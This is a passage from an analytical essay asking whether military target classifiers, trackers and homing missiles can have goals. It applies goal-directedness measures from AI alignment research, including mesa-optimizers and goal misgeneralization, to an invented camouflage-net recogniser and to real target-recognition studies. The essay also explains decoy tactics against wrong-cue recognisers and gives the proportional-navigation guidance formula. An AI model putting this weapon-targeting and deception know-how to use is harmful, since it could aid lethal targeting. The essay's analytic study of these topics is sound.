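| Reversed field: nets on ambulances, launchers bare | 2% | 0.595 | 98% | 0.595 |

In the mixed field, "netting" still predicts the labels as well as it did in training, but "launcher" predicts them no better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals, unlike spurious ones, might continue to predict behaviour when the distribution changes. They left the idea for later work and cited Langosco and colleagues' experiments as an example of the problem.

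In the reversed field, the recogniser almost always gives launchers the wrong label, yet "launcher" scores 0.595 again. This happens because β can be negative, which makes a system that reliably brings about the worst outcome as predictable as one that reliably brings about the best. MacDermott and colleagues discuss this in a footnote and offer a version of the score that is negative when a system does worse than random. An army should use that version, or it could mistake a consistent failure to recognise launchers for skill at recognising them.

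The score of 0.595 for "netting" is also weaker evidence of a goal than it looks. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic system has the highest possible score with respect to its own actions if one allows enough utility functions, so they expect little insight from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. The recogniser's supposed goal, a label that matches the nets, is only one step removed from its own output. The maximum score also rises with the number of options. A flawless classifier with AlexNet's 1,000 categories would score 6.9 nats per picture, ten times as much as the mouse that always finds its cheese. That is strong evidence against random labelling, but it doesn't show that the classifier is ten times more of an agent.

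Suppose instead that the utility counts only destroyed launchers, and that the recogniser's labels go into an archive that no one consults before a strike. Every way of labelling the photographs then leads to the same expected number of destroyed launchers. A model that assumes the recogniser aims to destroy launchers therefore predicts its labels no better than random guessing, and the recogniser's goal-directedness score is exactly zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove the general result (Proposition 3.3) that no system is goal-directed towards a utility its decisions cannot affect.

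The same recogniser could be connected to a weapon so that each "launcher" label triggers a strike that always hits. If a destroyed launcher is worth 1, any other destroyed vehicle −1, and no strike 0, the score on photographs like those in training rises from zero to 0.595. If the utility ignores other vehicles, the score is about 0.30, because the choice of label then affects the utility only for photographs of launchers. In the mixed field, the score is zero under either utility. The weights are identical throughout, so the rise from zero comes entirely from the connection to the weapon.

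### If the label had a different effect

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. Good results are not enough for agency, which the paper illustrates with a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit, by contrast, would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

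Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices cannot work well when a system has very few possible behaviours, because even a full description of them is short. Testing whether a system adapts avoids this difficulty, since a simple system can still adapt or fail to adapt.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on ice. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Experimenters could move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, give the mouse repeated trials and see whether it changes direction. They could also change how slippery the ice is. To find out whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, they would make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, position was only a means to the cheese.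 Finally, they could remove the effect of the mouse's choice, which would leave an agent no reason to adapt. Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm built on such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and utilities, under assumptions that include the agent adapting perfectly.

The frozen netting recogniser fails this test. If the army rewired its weapon so that the label "launcher" called off a strike instead of triggering one, the recogniser would still label photographs as before. An existing thermostat also fails, because it would not adjust if the heater started to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but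 the learned policy generally is not once it is frozen.

If the training process counts, the netting recogniser may also pass. If the army had reversed its scoring, so that "other vehicle" was the correct output for a launcher, training would have produced a recogniser with the opposite labels. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar result for actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts their reward. Their algorithm identifies the critic as an agent whose utility depends only on how close its predictions are to the actual reward, so a predictor can count as an agent in this framework. The parallel is imperfect because the critic's predictions guide the actor's choices, whereas a label in an unused archive doesn't affect any choices.

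Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about frozen systems and supervised training, as well as about the thermostat. Butlin holds that a system trained by reinforcement learning remains an agent after its weights are frozen, which Kenton and colleagues generally deny. Butlin also holds that supervised training does not produce goals, while Kenton and colleagues' definition seems to allow a system in supervised training to count as an agent. They disagree mainly about what counts as an effect of an output. A change in the training score is enough under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but Butlin requires the output to affect the inputs the system receives next.

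Neither approach is well suited to finding a *wrong* goal. When the invented drone that flies to nets is frozen, it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, so it has no goal. When its training process is included, the drone would learn to reach bare launchers if the army retrained it where launchers had no nets, so the experiments reveal the intended goal. Both results leave out the nets, which best predict where the frozen drone will fly.

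### Searching for the best option

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented within the system. Training can produce a model that is itself an optimizer, and its internal objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. In principle, investigators who found this search inside a system and could read its objective would know both that the system had a goal and what it was.

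To pass, the netting recogniser would have to generate candidate labels, or something similar, and compare them by an internal standard. A network could do this in principle, and only an examination of its internals could rule it out. But the netting error doesn't require any such search, because a feature that responds to nets, with a large weight in the last layer, would produce the same labels.

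Butlin has an objection that applies to tests that look only for reasoning at the moment of choice. Such a test would group DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning, with the image classifier AlexNet, because both do little of this reasoning. Yet DQN learned its moves because of the rewards they led to later. On Butlin's account, search does not guarantee agency either. Some translation programs compare many candidate sentences before producing one, but they do not select a sentence for its effect on the input they receive next. A program called R-Max passes both Butlin's test and the inner-search test. It learns tables of how its environment works, then calculates the results of every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps.

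The larger obstacle is practical. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained classifiers called probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights, but the probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since many arrangements of weights can serve the same goal.

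The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that the probes failed to detect a difference between the two groups of networks. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the probes' own biases may explain this failure. A network's weights determine how it classifies every input, so if the groups classified inputs differently, their weights must have differed too. Running the networks on test examples might have revealed the difference. For now, this favours tests of behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues reached the same judgement, although they expect that reading a network's internals could eventually identify goals more reliably when the distribution shifts.

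### One recogniser, different verdicts

| Test | Verdict on the invented netting recogniser | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| History (Butlin) | A function but no goal | Its labels did not affect later training photographs |
| Prediction (MacDermott and colleagues), utility "label matches net" | 0.595 out of a possible 0.693 | Nets predict its labels in training and in the field |
| Prediction, utility "launcher destroyed", labels unused | 0 | Its labels cannot change the outcome |
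| Adaptation (Kenton and colleagues), frozen | Not an agent | It would keep its labels if their effects changed |
| Adaptation, training included | Arguably an agent | Different scoring would have produced different labels |
| Inner search (Hubinger and colleagues) | Unknown | The error needs no search to explain it |

The recogniser does well on the prediction test because its labels follow nets closely. It fails the history test because training never selected those labels for their consequences. The results are compatible because the first test concerns present behaviour and the second concerns how that behaviour arose. Further photographs would not settle which test should decide whether the recogniser has a "goal".

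Prediction seems the most useful test for goal misgeneralization, because the concept is meant to help people predict where a competent system will go wrong. The test can also show from behaviour alone whether a recogniser responds to nets or launchers. But it adds something beyond saying that the recogniser follows the wrong cue only when the utility concerns an outcome that the recogniser's output helps bring about. A recogniser on its own has no such outcome, so the outcome would have to come from the system it is connected to.

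### Does the answer depend on the frame?

Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system has a goal never depends on the system alone. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work in biology and philosophy: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by whoever applies it, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

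For the boundary, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We may count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. For the source of action, they note that Kenton and colleagues themselves admit the result depends on which variables the investigator includes. A later abstract, Kenton, Kumar and Farquhar (2024), *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, says the method finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

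We have to choose what counts as a goal because almost any behaviour fits one, even that of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. Shah and colleagues' definition has the same problem. We also have to choose what counts as adaptation. We can call a fixed rule that gives each input its own output adaptive because its output varies with the input, or non-adaptive because the same input always produces the same output. The netting recogniser follows a rule of this sort.

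Others have made the same complaint about the adaptation test. Kenton and colleagues' method requires the investigator to separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from variables that describe how the world works, such as the slipperiness of the ice. MacDermott and colleagues show that one can draw essentially the same causal model with or without this separation, but that the method finds an agent only when the separation is made. Ryan Carey, a reader, raised a similar objection to the forum post that announced the work, *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022). He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen, and he doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

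In the *Discovering Agents* discussion, co-author Tom Everitt replied that repeated interactions provide a natural way to separate the variables. He added that a reflex would have been different had humans evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He also hoped to define "proper agents", which could adapt without redesign or retraining, a definition that would exclude the netting recogniser.

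The best reply to Abel and colleagues is that a result can be relative without being arbitrary. A car's speed depends on what you measure it against, but two people who agree on that can also agree on the speed. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, yet they leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible, and they suggest predictive power as a candidate. They also acknowledge that they have not formally defined a frame or proved their claim. In practice, the purpose of an inquiry often narrows the choice. An engineer deciding whether to retrain the recogniser has good reason to draw the boundary around it, while an investigator explaining why a missile hit an ambulance has good reason to include everything from the camera to the warhead.

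The reply would be stronger if small changes of frame usually did not change the verdict. Kenton expects that grouping variables more coarsely will not change whether a system contains any agency, though it may change the number of agents. In the actor-critic case, for example, a detailed model contains two agents and a coarser model only one. He had no results showing that his expectation holds generally. The boundary can also matter for the netting recogniser, which may change from failing to passing when its training process is included. Anyone who reports that a perception system has or lacks a goal should therefore state where they drew the boundary.

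### Does it depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as MacDermott and colleagues' measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

One of their arguments is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or only the protein in it, and its behaviour in the maze may fit all three. The netting recogniser raises the same problem, because it might respond to camouflage nets, nets of any kind, or a mottled green texture common in nets.

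Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases that they think break MacDermott and colleagues' measure. If a mouse will end up in a black hole whichever way it moves, random behaviour leads to the same result as the best possible behaviour, so even an aimless mouse seems to pursue the black hole perfectly. Proposition 3.3 gives a score of zero when a system has no influence over the outcome, but Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. This objection is weak because MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence that a system has a goal rather than behaving randomly, and a score of zero provides no such evidence. The mouse also scores zero, provided that its utility is the same whichever way it moves.

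A more serious problem arises when two agents respond to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze, so each mouse's best move depends on what the other does. The causal model then contains a loop, and methods for resolving it become exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows. Military deception has this structure. An enemy who discovers that the recogniser follows nets can uncover its launchers and put nets over decoys, so the placement of the nets then depends partly on the recogniser's behaviour. The scores for the mixed field depend on nets and launchers being independent, so they would no longer apply to the scenes the recogniser processes.

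Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying systems in realistic simulations instead of searching for goals inside them. They accept that the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. One can claim somewhat more, because how well a description predicts a system's behaviour does not depend on the observer, even though the observer chooses which descriptions to compare. Anyone who checks the invented recogniser against the same mixed photographs will find that "netting" matches 98 per cent of its labels and "launcher" 50 per cent.

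The army can compare finer descriptions in the same way. Photographs of fishing nets and vehicles with mottled green paint would help distinguish "camouflage net" from "any net" and from "green texture". If two descriptions predict the same label for every photograph the army could take, it can use either one.

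## Target classifiers

The army in the invented netting example had thousands of labelled photographs. Developers of real military recognisers often have far fewer, because armies restrict access to operational imagery and collecting more is expensive. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO used at most 24 training photographs of each of 15 vehicles, including the Leopard tank and the Fennek scout car. They started with a network that had already learned general visual features from large image collections, then trained it further on their photographs, each labelled with the vehicle's name and a box around it.

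To make up for the shortage, they added renderings of 3D models and pictures from an image generator that they had tuned on the same photographs. On 449 real test photographs, a recogniser trained only on renderings had an average precision of 26.6 per cent, compared with 83.1 for one trained only on the real photographs. Training on both raised the score to 87.9, and adding the generated pictures raised it to 88.4. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) treat the gap between synthetic and real images as a form of distribution shift.

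A recogniser gives each region of an image a score for each label it knows, and reports the regions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more real targets but also produces more false alarms, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists a balance between the two among the basic requirements. A person or a rule then determines the response to the report. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke with Military Times said that a human operator makes the final decision to strike. In an autonomous weapon, a rule could replace the operator, such as "attack if the score for 'launcher' is above 0.9".

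### The Air Force recogniser

A threshold is useful only if high scores usually go with correct labels, and in an experimental US Air Force program they did not. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported the case, based on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest of 13 December 2021, *Ukraine defense*, credits Defense One with the story.

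The 90 per cent figure was the program's confidence in its answers, not its measured accuracy. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" and called it "confidently wrong". If a program gives 100 labels, each with 90 per cent confidence, about 10 should be wrong if those scores are accurate. At 25 per cent accuracy, 75 would be wrong, and a confidence threshold of 0.8 would reject none of them.

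The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson blamed "the wrong training data", and Defense One cited the researcher Missy Cummings, who attributes such brittleness to training images that come too often from one vantage point. This explanation is plausible, but Defense One describes no test that changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles one at a time. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but the original report described only a test.

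It is also unclear what kind of error the program made. It may have relied on some feature that identified missiles only from the side, or its labels may have been close to random. If there were four equally common labels, random guessing would also be right 25 per cent of the time. The program's high confidence does not show which explanation is correct, because a network can be highly confident about an image unlike any in its training, whether or not its mistakes follow a pattern.

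To tell erratic failures from wrong-cue errors, a tester needs to know which wrong labels the recogniser gave, or what happens when only a suspected cue changes. More recent tests provide some of this information.

### Camouflage

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 military vehicles without camouflage. They then tested it on real photographs of seven of those vehicles under nets, foliage or multi-spectral camouflage (patterned material that changes a vehicle's surface but leaves most of its outline visible). This is roughly the invented example in reverse. Average precision, on a stricter scale that also rewards tightly fitting boxes, fell from 86.6 to 56.8. It was 60.4 for nets, 54.1 for foliage and 75.4 for multi-spectral camouflage. The vehicles were mostly close and easy to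 see, so the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart.

These scores do not show which vehicles the detector confused. Labelling most netted howitzers as the same type of tank would suggest that it followed a misleading cue, whereas varied labels would suggest that it failed erratically. Fokkinga and colleagues note more generally that average precision can obscure where errors come from.

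Stein and colleagues drew black bars across some training photographs, and the detector's score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 62.6, although the bars looked nothing like camouflage. Some of the original loss therefore happened because the detector couldn't cope with partly hidden vehicles, which sounds like a capability failure. But the detector may also have relied too heavily on one part, such as the gun barrel, and learned to use others when a bar covered it. Adding realistic synthetic camouflage raised the score further, to 69.9, which is compatible with both explanations.

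A single striking mistake is even weaker evidence. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 demonstration by a military sensor company where a targeting algorithm marked a tree and a person walking in a parking lot as identical targets. The algorithm may have responded to upright shapes in general, or it may have had no stable rule for such objects.

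### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

The clearest evidence of wrong-cue errors comes from synthetic aperture radar, which builds images of the ground from radar echoes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies of target recognition with this radar still use MSTAR, a 1990s set of images of ten military vehicles. Recognisers score near 99 per cent on MSTAR, but most of its public images come from one location, so Liu and colleagues built a larger set showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes.

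In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained separate networks on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and on that square alone. The table shows the percentage of vehicles each network identified correctly. For the last column, Shaya trained the networks on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

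| What the network received | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Square around the vehicle | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Random guessing | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On MSTAR, a classifier shown only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide identified the missing vehicle almost three times out of four. The familiar-scenes test on ATRNet-STAR divides images at random, so nearly identical views of one parked vehicle on the same patch of ground can appear in both the training and test sets. Some of the 63.3 per cent accuracy in that test may come from radar shadows that extend beyond the blanked-out square. But shadows should also help in new scenes, where accuracy from the background alone was only 6.9 per cent, so most of the information probably came from the ground.

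This does not prove that a network given the whole image uses the background, because the background-only networks had nothing else to learn from. Shaya cites more direct evidence from an earlier MSTAR experiment by Belloni and colleagues. The accuracy of a classifier trained on whole images fell from 98 to 33 per cent when they removed the background, and to 27 per cent when they removed the vehicle instead. Part of each drop may have occurred because images with a piece missing were unlike the training images, but the classifier evidently depended heavily on the background.

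On the new scenes, networks that received only the square around the vehicle did 8 points better than those that received the whole image, which is evidence that the background can mislead. This fits a wrong-cue error with the ground as the proxy. The 8 points are only a small part of the loss, however, since the networks trained on the square had scored 94.7 per cent on their training scenes. The rest could be erratic failure or more of the same error, because the square also contains ground, and the typical vehicle's box fills less than a third of the square.

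Pretraining on about 180,000 radar images did not remove the problem for the network SARATR-X. In familiar scenes, it correctly identified 67.5 per cent of vehicles from the background alone, but in new scenes it identified 16.8 per cent from whole images. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why ordinary classifiers tend to rely on such cues. Once a cue lets the network label most training examples correctly and confidently, those examples do little to change it further, so the network has little pressure to learn the intended features.

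### A new angle and an incomplete library

Shaya also tested changes in the depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down. With 230 training images of each vehicle, accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Networks trained at 15 degrees and tested at 60 were right 22.4 per cent of the time. So a change of angle alone can cause a loss of accuracy as severe as the one Simpson described, although this does not show that the angle was responsible in his case.

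In a further experiment, Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees and on 10 types at 15 degrees only, then tested them on all 40 types at 60 degrees. Accuracy on the 10 types was 9.0 per cent, even lower than when no vehicle had training images at 60 degrees. The networks labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of these 10 types as one of the other 30, which accounts for about 98 per cent of the mistakes on them. If those mistakes had been spread evenly over all the wrong labels, the figure would have been 77 per cent.

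According to Shaya, the networks learned to treat the look of a 60-degree image as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. That would be a wrong-cue error about which group the vehicle belonged to. The labels within the group may still have been erratic, but the results do not break them down by vehicle, so they cannot rule this out. Shaya describes the mistakes as confident identifications, but the experiment counted labels, not confidence scores, and the networks had no "unknown" label to choose.

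### The argument that classifiers have no goals

Even a perfectly systematic error may not involve a wrong goal. Butlin's history test suggests the following argument:

1. A system has a goal only if learning selected its outputs for their later effects.
2. Learning does not select a classifier's outputs in this way.
3. A classifier therefore has no goal.
4. A system with no goal cannot pursue the wrong one, so a classifier's errors under distribution shift are capability failures.

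Butlin defends something close to the first three steps. The fourth is an addition, and it needs a separate defence.

The first premise explains why a heart has a function but no goal, but it makes goals depend on facts that an observer may be unable to find out. An army that captures an enemy drone can watch it fly to nets repeatedly without knowing how it was trained. A defender of the premise can fairly reply that the drone may still have a goal even if the army lacks evidence about it. However, the army has little use for that evidence if it wants to predict where the drone will fly next.

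The second premise is more secure than the usual contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning implies. Butlin says that systems that learn which of several options brings the most reward, in a setting their choices don't change, are not generally agents, because they have no need to exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs. A recogniser rewarded for each correct label is similar if its labels don't affect which photograph comes next. The reinforcement learning that CSIS found in some Ukrainian recognition software therefore need not have given that software a goal.

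### A classifier that steers its own camera

Suppose the army connects the hypothetical netting recogniser to a drone's camera, and a hand-written rule turns the camera towards whichever region has the highest score for "launcher". The recogniser's outputs now affect its next inputs, and to an onlooker the camera would seem to hunt for nets. But the second premise still holds, because the recogniser learned from still photographs and its training never rewarded it for scores that led to a useful view. Butlin makes the same point about AlexNet, whose learning method could not have taken account of its labels' effects on later inputs even if there had been any.

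*Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026) presents a detector of camouflaged objects that chooses further views of a scene. If camouflage puts an early estimate in the wrong place, the error biases later measurements and the choice of views. In one failure, the detector marked a striped distractor and missed the target. A bad early estimate is enough to explain this failure, though it may look like pursuit of the wrong object.

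The premise fails if engineers train the camera movements by rewarding a correct final label. Training can then reinforce a turn for the view it leads to, which makes the system a controller as well as a classifier. If every launcher in its simulator carried a net, the system could learn to search for nets, and in the field it might pan past a bare launcher to reach a net. Under the history test, the system could then count as having a goal because of its camera movements, since the final label still does not affect any later view.

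### A classifier retrained on its own strikes

Suppose the army retrains the invented recogniser every week on the vehicles that the recogniser has helped to strike. If inspectors correctly identify the burnt ambulances, the new data contain nets without launchers, and the net loses its value as a cue. If the army instead records every struck vehicle as a launcher, each ambulance becomes another example that supports the false rule. Either way, the launchers without nets that the recogniser missed never enter the data, because nobody struck them.

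With the false records, the rule "a net means a launcher" persists because of its own effects. This need not contradict the second premise, because something can persist because of an effect without having been selected to produce it. Butlin cites a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, and poisoning people does not seem to be the leak's function. The weekly training likewise fits whatever labels the army recorded, without comparing possible rules by the records they will lead to.

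In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, a simulated agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. The agent learned continuously, so its growing skill changed the situations it learned from. It usually cut down all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long period before learning to leave enough standing. Shah and colleagues count the overcutting as goal misgeneralization. The agent could correct itself because losing the trees reduced its later reward. The recogniser with false records receives no such penalty, since every strike appears to confirm its rule.

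The premise would be in doubt if the army trained ten versions of the recogniser each month and kept the one with the most recorded hits. It would then be selecting versions for the effects of their labels, including any effects on the next month's data. Over many rounds, this could favour labels that produce recorded hits whether or not the targets are launchers. Butlin allows that selection, as well as learning, can produce goals, so the case for attributing a goal to the recogniser would be much stronger here, even if each version learned only from labelled photographs.

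### A vision-language model used as a classifier

A vision-language model learns from pictures and text together. An operator can ask it whether a photograph shows a launcher and use the answer as a label. General-purpose models can write whole answers, but the detector in Stein and colleagues' test is more limited and finds objects that match the words in a prompt.

Butlin argues that learning to predict text does not produce a goal, because a predicted word has no effect on the next training example. But if developers then train the model by reward, each word becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward depends on the whole answer. Training can then reinforce an early word for what it leads to, so the second premise fails for a model trained this way. It is less clear whether the premise fails when the answer is only the word "launcher", which has no later words to influence but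 comes from weights shaped by longer answers.

Any goal learned from such training might have little to do with nets. Suppose the raters preferred answers that found the object named in the question. The model points to an ambulance when asked "Where is the launcher?" but identifies the same vehicle correctly when asked "Where is the ambulance?" This error depends on what the operator asks, unlike the invented netting error, which depends on the net regardless of how the request is worded.

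Vision-language models can also fail in more familiar ways. Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that the image-processing part of these models learns mainly from ordinary colour photographs and may handle thermal imagery poorly, which would be a capability failure. Text in an image may also act as a wrong cue. Popular Science describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition algorithm identified it as an iPod.

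### Competent at the wrong thing

For an ordinary classifier, the second premise holds, but the fourth step still does not follow, because a capability failure requires incompetence. The hypothetical netting recogniser is very good at finding nets. It errs consistently by skilfully detecting the wrong thing. Those who would call this goal misgeneralization can reasonably say that the concept was meant to describe exactly this combination of competence and a wrong target.

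They can also point out that a system that is competent at the wrong thing may be worse than one that isn't competent at anything. When only the ambulances have nets, the invented recogniser does far worse than a coin toss. An enemy who knows the cue can also exploit it, while erratic errors are hard to exploit.

The published tests only partly support this. The misleading background in Shaya's new scenes lowered accuracy by 8 points to 22.8 per cent, still nine times the rate expected from guessing. The lowest result in the library experiment, 2.7 per cent for one group of ten vehicles, is about equal to chance. These recognisers relied on misleading cues, but none reliably got the answer backwards.

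What counts as "the wrong thing" depends on what the designers intended and where they meant the system to work, and this is as true of agents as of classifiers. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) observes that researchers usually call a correlation spurious if it fails to generalise, yet every correlation fails in some possible setting. The ground around a vehicle may be a good cue for an army that will only search one field. Similarly, following the expert bot worked well for Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent until the researchers replaced the bot.

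An ordinary classifier still has no tendency to bring about more of what it detects. Given a photograph of an empty field, the hypothetical recogniser outputs a low score for "launcher" and does nothing further. The hypothetical drone controller, over the same field, flies on until it finds a net, going around any hill that blocks its view. "Wrong-cue error" is therefore a more accurate name than "goal misgeneralization" for what the recogniser does on its own, because it lets us predict which photographs the recogniser will mislabel without falsely implying that it will look for them.

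## Trackers and homing guidance

Unlike a classifier, which processes each image separately, a tracker carries an estimate of its target from one image to the next. When that estimate steers a weapon, the weapon's movement changes what its sensor detects. Such a system can follow a vehicle around a hill even if it has no trained components, so behaviour that looks goal-directed does not require learning.

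### The tracker's cycle

Each time the sensor delivers new measurements, a tracker predicts where every object should be by now, matches the measurements to its predictions, and updates its estimates. The running record for one object is called a track.

Suppose a tracker follows the ambulance from the invented netting example along a straight road, with measurements once a second. It estimates that the ambulance is 100 metres along the road and moving at 10 metres per second, so it predicts 110 metres for the next second. Two measurements arrive, at 112 and 140 metres. The tracker accepts only measurements within 10 metres of its prediction, so it matches the first to the ambulance and leaves the second for another track. If the engineers set it to correct its position by half of the 2-metre difference and its speed by a fifth, the new estimate is 111 metres and 10.4 metres per second, and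 the next prediction is 121.4 metres.

Larger corrections let a tracker follow sudden turns, but they also add more of the sensor's noise to its estimates. The Kalman filter, a standard method, sets the size of each correction from the expected errors in the prediction and the measurement. If the ambulance goes behind trees and no measurement arrives, the tracker keeps predicting and usually searches a wider area until it finds a match or a rule makes it drop the track.

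The matching step can fail. If a lorry overtakes the ambulance behind the trees, the lorry may come out closer to the predicted position, and the tracker will then attach the ambulance's track to it and follow it as steadily as it followed the ambulance. The swap could as easily have gone the other way, so the steady tracking of the lorry is not evidence that the tracker was built to follow lorries. The mismatch is a capability failure, even though competent tracking comes after it.

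Video trackers also match by appearance. They store a description of the chosen object and look for the best match in the next frame. Many revise the description as the object turns or grows larger in the image. If a little of the background gets into the description, later revisions can add more background, until the tracker is following the background instead of the object.

### How a track steers a weapon

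Palumbo (2010), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, defines homing guidance as guidance that relies on target data from a sensor on the missile. He says it is accurate because the data keep improving as the missile nears the target.

The classic rule for turning these data into steering is proportional navigation. It uses the line of sight, the straight line from missile to target, and ModDB's *(GameDev) Introduction to Proportional Navigation (Part I)*, a tutorial for people who put homing missiles in computer games, writes the rule out as

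$$a = N\,V_c\,\dot{\lambda}$$

Here a is the acceleration at right angles to the line of sight, V<sub>c</sub> is the closing speed, λ̇ is the rate at which the line of sight turns, in radians per second, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5.

Suppose the target is 2,000 metres away, the closing speed is 500 metres per second, and the target is drifting across the line of sight at 40 metres per second. The line of sight then turns at 40/2,000 = 0.02 radians per second, or a little over one degree per second. With N = 3, the commanded acceleration is 3 × 500 × 0.02 = 30 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity. If the missile did not correct its course, it would pass the target four seconds later at a distance of 160 metres. If the target holds its course and the missile responds perfectly, the correction reduces both the turning rate and the commanded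 acceleration to half after two seconds and to zero at impact.

Sailors use the same geometry to watch for collisions, since a ship that gets closer on a constant bearing will hit them. A missile that keeps its line of sight to the target from turning therefore flies towards where the target will be, although the rule never calculates that position.

Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd's *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance* (2010) describes proportional navigation as reliable and robust over 50 years of use. It has limits against agile targets. Their *Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques* (2010) recounts that by the mid-1970s, forecasts of highly manoeuvrable aircraft and supersonic cruise missiles suggested that proportional navigation might no longer be enough, and designers turned to optimal control theory. In that approach, engineers explicitly write the objective, such as minimising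 the final miss distance plus the effort spent on steering, and derive the commands that best achieve it.

In either approach, the steering depends on the tracked point's position and motion. The proportional navigation rule is the same whether that point is on a launcher or an ambulance.

### A purposeful torpedo

The claim that such a machine has a purpose is older than machine learning. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor. The device was meant to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between an actual state and an intended one.

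They published the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). The paper defines behaviour as any externally observable change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone's behaviour is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event.

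Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". Suppose it steers by the noise of a ship's propellers. If the noise comes from the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left, and the rudder eases off as the noise moves towards the centre. After launch, the torpedo keeps using the remaining error to correct its own aim, which engineers call negative feedback. A gun does not qualify as intrinsically purposeful, because its aim comes from the person who points it, and that person can also fire it at random. A clock doesn't qualify either, because although its makers had a purpose, its movement is not directed to any final condition.

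Feedback can also make the machine miss if each correction overshoots by more than the last, so that it swings ever more widely. That would be a capability failure, unlike a torpedo homing smoothly on the wrong ship.

A classifier on its own has no purpose in this sense either. A tracker without a weapon is harder to categorize. It corrects its estimate using the difference between prediction and measurement, which resembles negative feedback. But in the 1943 paper, "output" means a change in the surroundings, and the estimate changes nothing outside the computer until someone connects it to a camera mount or a rudder.

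### Taylor's criticism and later philosophy

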